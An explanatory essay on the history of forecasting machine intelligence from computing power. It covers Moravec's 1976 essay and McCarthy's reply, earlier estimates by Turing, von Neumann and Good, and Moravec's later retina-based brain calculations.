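# Early forecasters who expected computing power to drive machine intelligence

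## Forecasting machine intelligence from computing power: the terms and the argument

From the 1950s on, a minority of researchers and writers argued that machines would become intelligent mainly because computers became fast and cheap enough. Most people in artificial intelligence (AI) disagreed, because they thought the field lacked ideas and good programs, and that a faster computer would only run a bad program faster. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar growth curves to predict dates, and several groups of researchers reached a related view after their own programs kept improving with more computing and more data.

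Developers of the largest AI systems have since spent money as if the minority was right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the growth in computing used to train leading systems at four to six times a year since 2010. Language models largely drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under human direction. It is harder to settle how much credit the early forecasters deserve for foreseeing this growth, because such a forecast has several parts and a forecaster can get some right and others wrong.

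### Counting operations

An operation is one elementary step of a computer, such as adding two numbers. Moravec and others of his time counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Most people now count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s measures speed, while FLOP measures a total amount, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10¹⁸ FLOP. Speed determines whether a computer can run a finished system in real time, and the total amount matters for producing a system that learns from data. Both are informally called "compute".

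MIPS cannot be converted exactly to FLOP/s. Some instructions only move data, and a modern processor can do many arithmetic operations with a single instruction, so any comparison of a 1998 forecast with a 2026 chip is approximate. FLOP/s ratings also depend on how precisely the chip stores each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives the speed of GPUs (graphics processors, which do many simple calculations in parallel) in a 32-bit format that holds about seven decimal digits, while newer chips often run faster in less precise formats.

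Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 graphics processor delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000 in 2020, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Forecasters want to know how quickly that ratio rises. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the performance a dollar bought in AI chips grew by about 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. But the ratio hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

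The rate also depends on which machines one counts. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a doubling every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine learning researchers typically use, and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. A millionfold improvement, which takes twenty doublings, would take 41 years at the first rate and 59 at the second.

Moore's law is a narrower claim, though people often use the name loosely for the falling price of computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, they showed how many components per chip gave the lowest cost per component between 1959 and 1964. He extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975, a doubling every year. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reproduces a passage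 in which he expected that rate to hold for at least ten years and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". No physical principle guarantees the trend, and in 1975 Moore slowed the rate to a doubling every two years.

Forecasters of machine intelligence extended such trends over several decades. They had some justification, since the price of computing was already falling before the chip was invented. Moravec (1998) calculated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, while engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

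### Written programs and learned programs

When these forecasts began, most AI researchers, including leading figures such as Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, worked in the symbolic tradition. Their programs manipulated symbols that stood for facts, following handwritten rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a rash, consider measles." Computing power helps such a program only up to a point, because a computer a thousand times faster still lacks any rule the programmer left out. Chess was the major exception. According to Moravec, computer chess combined a handful of good ideas with a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could examine.

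In an exchange with commentators on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec argued that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He said that most human skill is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and a vast store of knowledge.

A neural network learns its task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has an adjustable strength, or parameter. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the "loss"), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over many examples, and the parameters come to store what the network has learned. Connectionism is the research tradition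 that tries to explain and build intelligence with such networks, and deep learning means training networks with many layers. Nearly all the computation is multiplication and addition that a processor can do in parallel, which is why GPUs suit it.

Text-reading software illustrates how extra computing power can change the way programs are made. By Moravec's account, widely available computers reached 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s, when good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He concluded that learning becomes more competitive with hand-crafting as machines get faster, because larger programs have more parameters than programmers can tune. That is plausible, but learning methods were also improving in those years, and he did not try to separate the two causes.

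Learning matters to the argument from computing power because, as Carlsmith points out, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Forecasters can therefore express at least part of the software problem in the same units as the hardware, whereas with hand-written programs they have to guess when somebody will have the ideas.

A scaling law is a measured regularity in how a model's error falls as its size, its training data or its training compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next piece of a text. They found that, so long as model size and data keep up, the loss L falls with training compute C roughly as

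L ∝ C^(−α)

where α is a small positive number that comes from the experiments. On such a curve every doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. If α were 0.05, say, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11 per cent, so progress would be predictable and also expensive. Some of their trends ran over more than six factors of ten without a sign of bending, although they expected performance to flatten out eventually.

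The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple learning methods become generally intelligent at a large enough scale. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen published after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, traces the idea to a few pioneers of connectionism and to later deep learning researchers. Scaling laws lend the hypothesis some support but cannot establish it, because they describe errors in predicting text, and nobody has a formula for converting those errors into a measure of general intelligence.

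### The argument in four steps

Forecasts from computing power mostly share one form:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does, usually in operations per second.
2. Extrapolate the price-performance trend to the year in which a computer at some chosen price reaches that figure.
3. Assume some way in which the software will arrive.
4. Read off a date for human-level machine intelligence.

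Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names two building blocks for such forecasts, both about hardware: the long and fairly smooth rise in price-performance, and rough bounds on the brain's computation.

No instrument measures the brain's speed in FLOP/s, so researchers have to infer it. They can model what the brain's cells do, or they can start with a part of the nervous system whose job machines can already do and scale up, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith weighed several methods and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain, given the right software, but stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus. His figures leave out memory and the speed at which data moves, and fast arithmetic units sit idle without enough of both.

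On an exponential curve, a ten-thousandfold range spans only about thirteen doublings, or some 23 years at the recent rate that Epoch AI measured. That is a wide window for a date, but still narrow enough to be informative.

The extrapolation can mislead even if the trend holds, because someone has to use the cheap computing for AI. Moravec estimated that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS because funding had shrunk and more research groups shared it. The forecast date depends just as much on the assumed price of the machine. Moravec based his date on a $1,000 machine because he thought nobody would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person. A forecaster who expected governments or companies to pay millions would have predicted a much earlier year from the same trend.

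Most criticism has concerned the software. Sarma and colleagues object that compute-based models assume, without demonstrating, that brain-equivalent compute (the speed needed to do what a brain does) will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Carlsmith adds that learned systems take far more computing to train than to run. Moravec and Kurzweil knew the general objection and offered further arguments against it. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted that computers would keep getting about a thousand times faster per decade, which would give the supercomputers of 2031 the raw power of 10,000 human brains. He classed this among the "trivial predictions", but treated whether theory and software would keep up as a separate question. He was hopeful that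 they would, because learning algorithms were improving quickly.

A forecaster can correctly predict when affordable hardware will match the brain and still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose that in 2000 she estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, when $1,000 buys 10⁹ FLOP/s. Hardware must then improve a millionfold, or about twenty doublings. She assumes one doubling every eighteen months, which gives thirty years, and expects the software to be ready in time, so she predicts human-level AI for 2030. In 2030 a $1,000 machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s goes on sale, and her brain estimate proves correct. But nobody can write a program that learns a trade or carries out a plan over several months, and researchers don't find the missing methods until 2050, twenty years after her predicted date for human-level AI.

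In a different scenario, the brain needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times her estimate, so the $1,000 machine won't arrive until 2045, fifteen years late. A company spends $1 million instead, gets the required speed in 2030, and produces the software by training on data. Human-level AI arrives in the year she named because her errors about the brain and the budget cancelled out.

### Futurists, researchers and how to judge them

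The people who made or encouraged such forecasts fall into two groups. Futurists, chiefly Moravec and Kurzweil, extrapolated hardware trends to forecast dates. Researchers found that their own methods improved with more compute and data. These researchers included the connectionists of the 1980s, the engineers who built language software from statistics, the first people to train neural networks on GPUs, and the deep learning researchers who bet on scale before OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Shane Legg, a machine learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, belongs to both groups because he also published a date. Moravec partly belongs to both too, since his 1998 paper opens with thirty years of results from computer vision, in which 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

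Hardware trends apply in principle to every task, but no experiment shows which abilities a given amount of computing power will produce. Researchers' experiments linked computing power directly to ability, but only on the tasks tested, and they left open how far the improvement would go. Few of the researchers published a predicted year, and their reputation for foresight rests partly on their later recollections, which are weaker evidence than predictions published before the results.

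Each forecaster's argument has four parts: the hardware trend, the amount of compute needed, the route to working systems, and the date. The hardware trend is the easiest to check because prices and chip speeds are on record. The amount of compute is harder, because nobody can directly verify an estimate of the brain's computing power. The closest check is how much computing it takes to train and run real systems that do things only people could do before. A forecaster was right about the route if working systems came about as described, whether through hand-written programs, imitation of the brain's circuits or learning from data.

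A forecast date depends on which capability is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and they list seven other definitions in use. They also report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median year of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These medians are 69 years apart, so a forecaster's date can be judged only against the target the forecaster named at the time.

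## Moravec's 1976 essay on raw power and the estimates that came before it

### Turing, von Neumann and Good

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer storing roughly 10⁹ bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes.

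Turing estimated how much storage a machine would need to hold a typed conversation. He reported that estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, and thought the brain probably used most of its capacity to keep visual impressions, which matter little in a typed conversation. He therefore put the requirement at 10⁹ bits, half of what he reckoned the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* holds. Engineers in 1950 could already manage 10⁷. He thought machines probably needed no more speed, because the parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

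That left programming, which Turing called the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at his pace for fifty years might finish the job. That comes to about 10⁹ digits, so his estimate had them filling the whole store by hand. He wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would have little to write. The experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing had taught a small machine a few things with rewards and punishments, but he did not consider the experiment a success.

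By 2000 ordinary personal computers had 10⁹ bits of memory, but no program played the imitation game as well as Turing had forecast. That failure alone doesn't show whether programming was the main problem, as he had argued, or 10⁹ bits was too few.

Turing's remark about speed also left out the number of neurons. A computer of 1950 did roughly one thing at a time, while billions of neurons work at once. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann, the mathematician for whom the standard computer layout is named, estimated that the central nervous system had around 10¹⁰ neurons and that any man-made automaton had between 10³ and 10⁶ parts. He added that people had no experience with systems as complex as the brain. He planned to extend the comparison in lectures at Yale in 1956 but fell ill. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, the unfinished manuscript,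 *The Computer and the Brain*, was published in May 1958, after his death.

In it von Neumann compared neurons with artificial components for size, speed and energy use. Vacuum tubes were much faster than neurons, but according to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a University of Houston series, he pointed out that neurons work in parallel. He also estimated the brain's memory at about 10²⁰ bits, assuming that it stores every nerve impulse of a lifetime. That is a hundred thousand times the highest estimate Turing had mentioned, and almost certainly too high. Von Neumann thought that machines had too few parts and that engineers did not know how to organise as many as were needed.

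In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962), a statistician who had worked with Turing, guessed that machines able to set off an explosive development in science would arrive in 1978. He suspected that better programming alone might not be enough, and that engineers might have to build networks resembling the brain and train them as one trains a baby. In a note, he passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks may mislead when the networks have too few components, much as a small model can mislead a mechanical engineer. Neither man had evidence for this, but it is an early statement of the idea that a learning network might have to be large before anyone could judge it.

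In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and expected it to design still better machines. He gave the cerebral cortex about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other). He thought computers would probably gain a millionfold speed advantage over the brain. A machine that dealt with one neuron at a time would then be 5,000 times too slow, even if a single pulse could do everything a neuron does. Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", though he allowed that one built from reliable components might need far fewer operations than the brain performs.

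Good estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. To value the machine, he used an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, but he doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of that sum before seeing a working machine. He therefore thought the field lacked both money for parallel hardware and an understanding of the brain or of thought. He did not expect programmers to have to supply all the knowledge, because a network with well-chosen parameters would learn from experience and largely handle meaning by itself. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Both that forecast and his 1978 date were wrong.

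### Evolution and flight

As a doctoral student at Stanford University in the 1970s, Moravec struggled to make a computer see, which led him to the question of computing power. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, an essay dated 12 May, Moravec (1976) argued that the computers AI researchers used were about a million times too weak, that this explained much of the field's disappointing progress, and that industry could close the gap in ten years. His adviser John McCarthy, a leading figure in symbolic AI, replied with a page of objections and one large concession in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1976), a file dated 29 May.

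Moravec began by arguing that if evolution had produced intelligence several times, it could not be as hard to build as people assumed. Vertebrates and molluscs both descend from something like a hydra, a simple animal with a net of nerves. The vertebrate line led to birds and mammals. The mollusc line produced mostly shellfish, but also octopus and squid, whose large brains and eyes evolved independently of ours. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl, leaves, returns to probe it again, and finally grips the bowl and pulls on the cork. Crows can tell how many objects they see, up to seven, without counting, while people manage three or four. Birds also do their cleverest learning with brain regions that mammals don't have.

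Moravec also explained why evolved or quickly built things use more parts than they need. Finding the best arrangement of components requires examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of components. Building small subassemblies first and then combining them is far faster, but the result uses more components than the best design would. On this view, a shortage of computing power leaves too little room for these inefficient designs.

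McCarthy rejected part of this, calling it fallacious to argue for neural networks on the ground that animals have them, because evolution can't reach every design that an engineer can. He added that he might have misunderstood the point. He also remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms, but if anything that helps Moravec, since it leaves less time for the brain to evolve. A greater weakness in Moravec's argument is that only one line has produced science and engineering, even though octopuses and crows are evidence that problem solving of their kind arises readily once animals have neurons. Moravec himself granted that no other species has a culture like ours.

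His second analogy was flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people flew. Moravec wrote that an aircraft with too little power for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to fly, but that with enough power even a shingle will go up. Engineers made their best progress on aerodynamics after they had bad aeroplanes to experiment with. He thought AI researchers were instead trying to design the perfect aircraft from first principles, when they already knew brute-force solutions (methods that rely on large amounts of computation) to most of their problems and lacked only machines fast enough to run them.

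McCarthy shared "the general optimism" but called the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false". Whether the flight analogy holds depends on who was right, because more engine power helps a builder who already has a wing, even a poor one, and McCarthy doubted that AI had an equivalent.

Moravec had a second, better argument, which didn't require anyone to know the solution beforehand. He wrote that more power would let researchers run competing schemes and compare them by experiment, and the results would suggest improvements. Researchers could also write in convenient languages instead of tuning every instruction by hand. By his figures, a program in interpreted Lisp, the favourite language of AI, ran 10 to 100 times slower than hand-tuned code but was much easier to write. Better systems would then help people build the next ones.

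### How far short the machines fell

The standard AI computer was the PDP-10 made by Digital Equipment Corporation, in its KA model. Moravec estimated its shortfall in two ways, the first of which started from sight:

- The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points.
- The eye handles about ten pictures a second.
- The part of the cortex that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, such as picking out edges. He therefore assumed a thousand operations on every picture.

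That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-point picture. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one, with carefully hand-written code, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this by roughly a factor of ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and arrived at 100,000 PDP-10s. The shakiest assumption is that the cortex does as much computation per layer as the neurons next to the retina, which were the only ones scientists understood well.

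McCarthy used this arithmetic to propose a test. He first asked for a larger discount, but pointed out that even without one, a thousand operations on a single picture at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, less than nine hours. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could demonstrate it on one picture by letting the machine run.

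McCarthy's objection is strong because a slow computer can carry out any program a fast one can, given time and memory, so a shortage of speed does not explain why nobody had shown the program working on a single image. Moravec's own discount would cut the run to three or four hours, which makes the objection harder to answer. However, McCarthy's test does not address the argument from experiment, which Moravec later relied on more heavily.

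For his second estimate Moravec needed a unit that would apply to brains and computers alike, and he took it from information theory. Suppose a device can move from its present state to any of N next states, all equally likely, in t seconds. He defined its "compute power" as

CP = log₂N / t

in bits per second. A rock scores zero because an observer can predict exactly what it will do next. In one microsecond the PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers (small fast stores in the processor) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That is 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 million bits per second. Many instruction sequences lead to the same result in a different order, however, and when Moravec removed those duplicates he was left with 8.5 million. He rounded the total, with data arriving from disk, up to 10⁷. Researchers who shared the machine got about a tenth of that each, and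 one who used an interpreted language might get 10,000 bits per second.

For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond. If any neuron can change independently of the others, the number of possible next states is 2 to the power of 40 billion, and

CP = 40×10⁹ bits / 10⁻³ s = 40×10¹² bits per second.

Moravec described this as about a million times the power of the PDP-10. By his own figures it was four to five million times, but this error is small compared with the others.

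Moravec removed redundant sequences from the computer's score but removed nothing from the brain's, although neurons don't fire independently and rarely fire anywhere near a thousand times a second. These choices inflate the brain's score. He also credited each neuron with a single bit, regardless of the work it does in combining thousands of inputs, which lowers the score. He acknowledged that some of his assumptions were "not unassailable".

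Moravec also acknowledged that the PDP-10's processor would come much closer to the brain if engineers could rewire it for each new task. It contained perhaps 100,000 switching devices, each able to change state in 100 nanoseconds, so the same formula would then give it 10¹² bits per second, only forty times less than the brain. Most of the millionfold gap therefore comes from the processor's general-purpose design, which fetches instructions one at a time while most of the circuitry stands idle. Moravec noted that cheap custom chips might make his figures too pessimistic. Good had seen the same waste ten years earlier when he argued for parallel machines.

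### A million dollars in ten years

Moravec based the second half of the forecast on prices. A transistor cost $100 around 1950, $1 in 1960, and about eight cents in 1965 as part of an integrated circuit. He found that the price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, counting gains in speed and reliability. It fell faster at times when a product became cheap enough for a mass market. Transistor radios had reached that point in the early 1960s, pocket calculators were reaching it in 1976, and Moravec expected small processors in washing machines, televisions and cars to reach it next. In such periods, he wrote, prices could drop a hundredfold in five years. He therefore forecast that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold by 1981 and then the usual tenfold by 1986, a thousandfold in all.

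Moravec took his starting price from the LSI-11, a small computer then on sale. It cost under $500 in large quantities, and another $500 would buy more memory. He judged the result "somewhat less powerful" than a PDP-10. By his estimate, a million of these would match a person, at a cost of a billion dollars in 1976. A thousandfold fall in prices would reduce that to a million dollars. Without a mass-market boom, the ordinary trend would have brought the price to ten million dollars in 1986 and a million in about 1991.

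Moravec spent much of the essay on how to connect many processors so that they could work as one powerful computer. He extended a design by the engineer Kenneth Batcher in which every processor sends a message at the same time. The network sorts the messages by destination and delivers to each processor the most urgent message addressed to it. A network for about a thousand processors would need roughly four chip packages per processor and would deliver a message in one or two microseconds. A million processors would need only about thirteen packages each, because the number of packages per processor grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. He thought a thousand processors would suffice if each was large and fast enough. He also sketched a version of Lisp in which a processor evaluating a function would hand each argument to a different free processor.

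This machine shows what kind of software Moravec had in mind. He expected programmers to write it in Lisp or Algol, which are general-purpose languages, and he called statements in such high-level languages "probably the quickest route to human equivalence". Turing had wanted to educate a child program, and Good had wanted a network that learns from rewards. Moravec's hardware forecast was the most detailed of the three, but in 1976 he said the least about how a machine would acquire its knowledge. He expected software to improve because experiments would run faster and programming tools would get better. Those changes would make programmers more productive, but programmers would still have to work out what to write.

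At the end of the essay, under the heading "Bombast", Moravec asked why so few colleagues shared a view he found obvious. He wrote that many had suspected in the early days that their computers were too small. Computers had since improved tenfold every five years, and the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". He thought researchers had stopped mentioning the problem partly from wishful thinking and partly because they might lose their funding if they called their machines hopeless. He also accused leading figures of snobbery for wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics, where the laws come first and engineering follows. He added that rocket engineers had not waited for universal laws of rocket construction.

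Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that McCarthy had said in many essays that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy's comments from 1976 support this recollection. He wrote that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce either one, even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for.

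But he granted that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed. The two men agreed more than their language suggests. They disagreed about what a researcher with a fixed budget should do in 1976, and about whether faster machines would lead to new ideas or only run the old ones faster.

In the half century since, nobody has got anything like human-level ability out of a machine as slow as a PDP-10 with about a megabyte of main memory. This counts against McCarthy but doesn't prove him wrong, since a sufficiently clever program might exist that nobody has found. His doubt about a billionfold increase has held up better. The V100 graphics processor, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, was very roughly a hundred million times as fast as a PDP-10, so a rack of them was more than a billion times as fast. The programs that made good use of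 such hardware learned from data and did not come out of the symbolic methods of 1976.

### The 1977 and 1978 versions

Moravec rewrote the essay for a general audience as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he dated July 1976 and revised in 1978. He merged the two texts into *Intelligent Machines* (1977). Both rewritten texts keep the sentence about known brute-force solutions that McCarthy had called false. They also add a firmer version of the argument from evolution, which holds that we should not expect to find in nature any device too difficult for human technology to design, so anything that evolved can't be impossibly hard to build. This argument supports the possibility of machine intelligence but doesn't help predict when it will arrive.

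The most useful addition is Moravec's account of his own work on a program to drive a vehicle through a cluttered space using a television camera. He had written it to compute only what it needed, but it still took several minutes to process each picture. Often he could tell whether a change had improved the program only after tens of pictures, or hours of running. Many promising ideas would have made it another 10 or 100 times slower, so he could not reasonably try them. One was to take pictures more often than once every two feet, which needed hardly any new programming and which he was almost certain would help.

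This partly meets McCarthy's test. A researcher who already has the right program can wait two days for it to process one picture, but one who is still looking for it has to try many wrong ones. At 160,000 seconds a picture, testing one program on twenty pictures would occupy a PDP-10 for 37 days. On this account, slow hardware holds back the discovery of ideas as well as the running of programs. Moravec could offer only his own experience as evidence, but the mechanism is specific and doesn't require a known solution.

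Moravec also took an example from chess, outside his own laboratory. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open Championship against strong human players, running on a Control Data computer about twenty times as fast as those that earlier chess programs had used. Moravec complained that AI researchers had settled on computers "less powerful than absolutely necessary" even though much faster machines were on the market. But chess was an especially favorable case for his argument, because researchers already knew a brute-force method for it, examining more sequences of moves, and nobody had an equivalent for common sense.

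He also charted computers and animals on a single scale of computing power. The PDP-10 was at about 10⁷ bits per second, above a slug and below a bee, while the largest scientific computers were roughly level with the bee. Human vision was near 10¹² and the whole human nervous system at 4×10¹³. Moravec wrote that he had derived the factor of a million in two different ways. The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the first method measured only vision and the second the entire brain, and both relied on generous rounding.

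He also stated his assumption about software outright in the 1978 text. He wrote that if the hardware for human equivalence arrived in ten years and software development "keeps pace", machines that think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years, and fifteen years later they would cost as much as a pocket calculator. His one reason for expecting software to keep pace was that big computers are great programming aids. Turing had at least estimated the work for his one game, at 3,000 person-years of typing. Moravec made no such estimate, though he needed one for his date as much as he needed the price curve.

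### What had happened by 1986

In 1986, no human-equivalent computer was on sale for a million dollars, and no machine at any price could think as well as a person. Moravec's hardware forecast was wrong by a wide margin. In his 2004 account, he wrote that AI researchers had used million-dollar computers in the 1970s, and that by the mid-1980s workstations with the same power cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 each, a million dollars would have bought fifty workstations, but he had projected that it would buy the equivalent of a million.

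The comparison is a little unfair to Moravec, since a workstation came with a screen, a disk and far more memory than the bare processor he had priced. The price of that much computing power fell from around a million dollars to tens of thousands in a decade or so, which is close to the long-run trend he had identified, a hundredfold every ten years. But the extra factor of ten that he expected from a boom in small processors did not appear. Probably more important, he overestimated how much computing power $1,000 bought in 1976. If a $1,000 machine had come close to a PDP-10 that year, nobody would have paid tens of thousands for the same power ten years later.

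Moravec later attributed the slow progress of AI to a plateau in its computing power near 1 MIPS, which by his 2004 account ended around 1990. Prices had fallen throughout the plateau, but AI laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. By the mid-1990s expensive workstations had reached 100 MIPS, and robots began to do things that had been "impossible dreams", such as driving long distances fast.

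The plateau is only approximate. McCarthy's figures imply that the KL-10 of 1976 ran five times as fast as the older model, and chess programmers had found something even faster. By Moravec's 1976 figures, a researcher who traded a tenth of a shared PDP-10 for a whole workstation also gained about a factor of ten. But nobody in AI had anything close to a thousandfold increase in speed, let alone a millionfold one, so the years up to 1986 did not test whether raw power would bring intelligence. In 1976 Moravec had assumed, without discussing it, that somebody would pay for such an increase.

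Moravec later remembered the cost of his forecast differently. In 2004 he recalled an estimate of a trillion operations a second, which roughly matches the essay, since a million machines at 1 MIPS each would supply it. He also recalled that reaching it in ten years would take an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme and a few billion dollars. The essay of May 1976 made a bolder forecast, which failed. It put the cost at a million dollars and mentioned no such effort. He dated his first write-up to 1974, so he may have been remembering an earlier draft, written when a million processors would have cost about a billion dollars.

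Moravec wrote that by the end of the 1970s he could see that no Apollo project for AI was coming. He extended his forecast to about twenty years, assuming that someone would spend as much on the problem as the nuclear weapons laboratories spent on theirs. This revised forecast came closer. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers could do more than ten trillion operations a second, though robot builders could not use them. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine of that speed for about six million dollars. That was more than a trillion operations a second per million dollars, roughly what Moravec had predicted for 1986. The hardware he had priced was therefore available at most eighteen years late, but no one had built a human-level machine with it.

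By the mid-1980s Moravec had stopped expecting AI researchers to get even a supercomputer. He decided to make his case again in a book and to redo his estimate of the brain's computing power, starting from the retina, the one part of the nervous system whose job machines could already partly do.

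## Moravec's retina calculation and its dates, 1988–1998

### From one retina to a whole brain

Moravec's new estimate compared the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with a computer program that does the same job. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, an extract from his second book, *Robot*, Moravec (1998) explained that he started with the retina because researchers understand it better than most nerve tissue and its function is straightforward compared with the rest of the brain.

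Each of the optic nerve's million fibres reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec kept his 1976 figure of ten images a second, and reckoned that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. That gives

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. In 1988 only a supercomputer such as the Cray-2 ran that fast.

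The method does not depend on any theory of what a single neuron computes. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges that the economist Robin Hanson opened, one critic argued that tiny structures inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from the retina's output, so his figure already accounted for every mechanism that contributes to that output. This is a good answer as long as the retina does little besides detect edges and motion, but he granted that the retina might produce "results no one yet suspects".

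Nobody had programs that did the work of the rest of the brain, so Moravec scaled up from the retina. *Mind Children* (1988) put the whole brain at 10¹³ operations a second, ten thousand times his figure for the retina. In his 2004 account he recalled scaling by the number of neurons, but the counts he published in 1998, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, have a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the brain at 10¹². He must have used a higher count in 1988 or raised the ratio for some other reason.

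In 1998 Moravec scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He took the brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres to be about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Replying to commentators, he argued that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones with the same material and energy, so brains should get the most computation out of each cubic centimetre, however many cells it holds.

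The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a poor measurement. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which implies a brain-to-retina volume ratio of at least 30,000. Anatomists put the area of the human retina at about ten square centimetres, which lowers the ratio to several thousand and the estimate back to between 10¹² and 10¹³.

Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred to count neurons. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina and concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small. But his multiple was smaller than Moravec's, so it would lower the estimate. He also made a second estimate by grouping the cells of the cortex into about 10⁸ columns. He assumed that each column connects to one per cent of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ links, and that each link carries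 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, this comes to 10¹⁶ instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that counting signals measures the "fuss" of a computation instead of its result.

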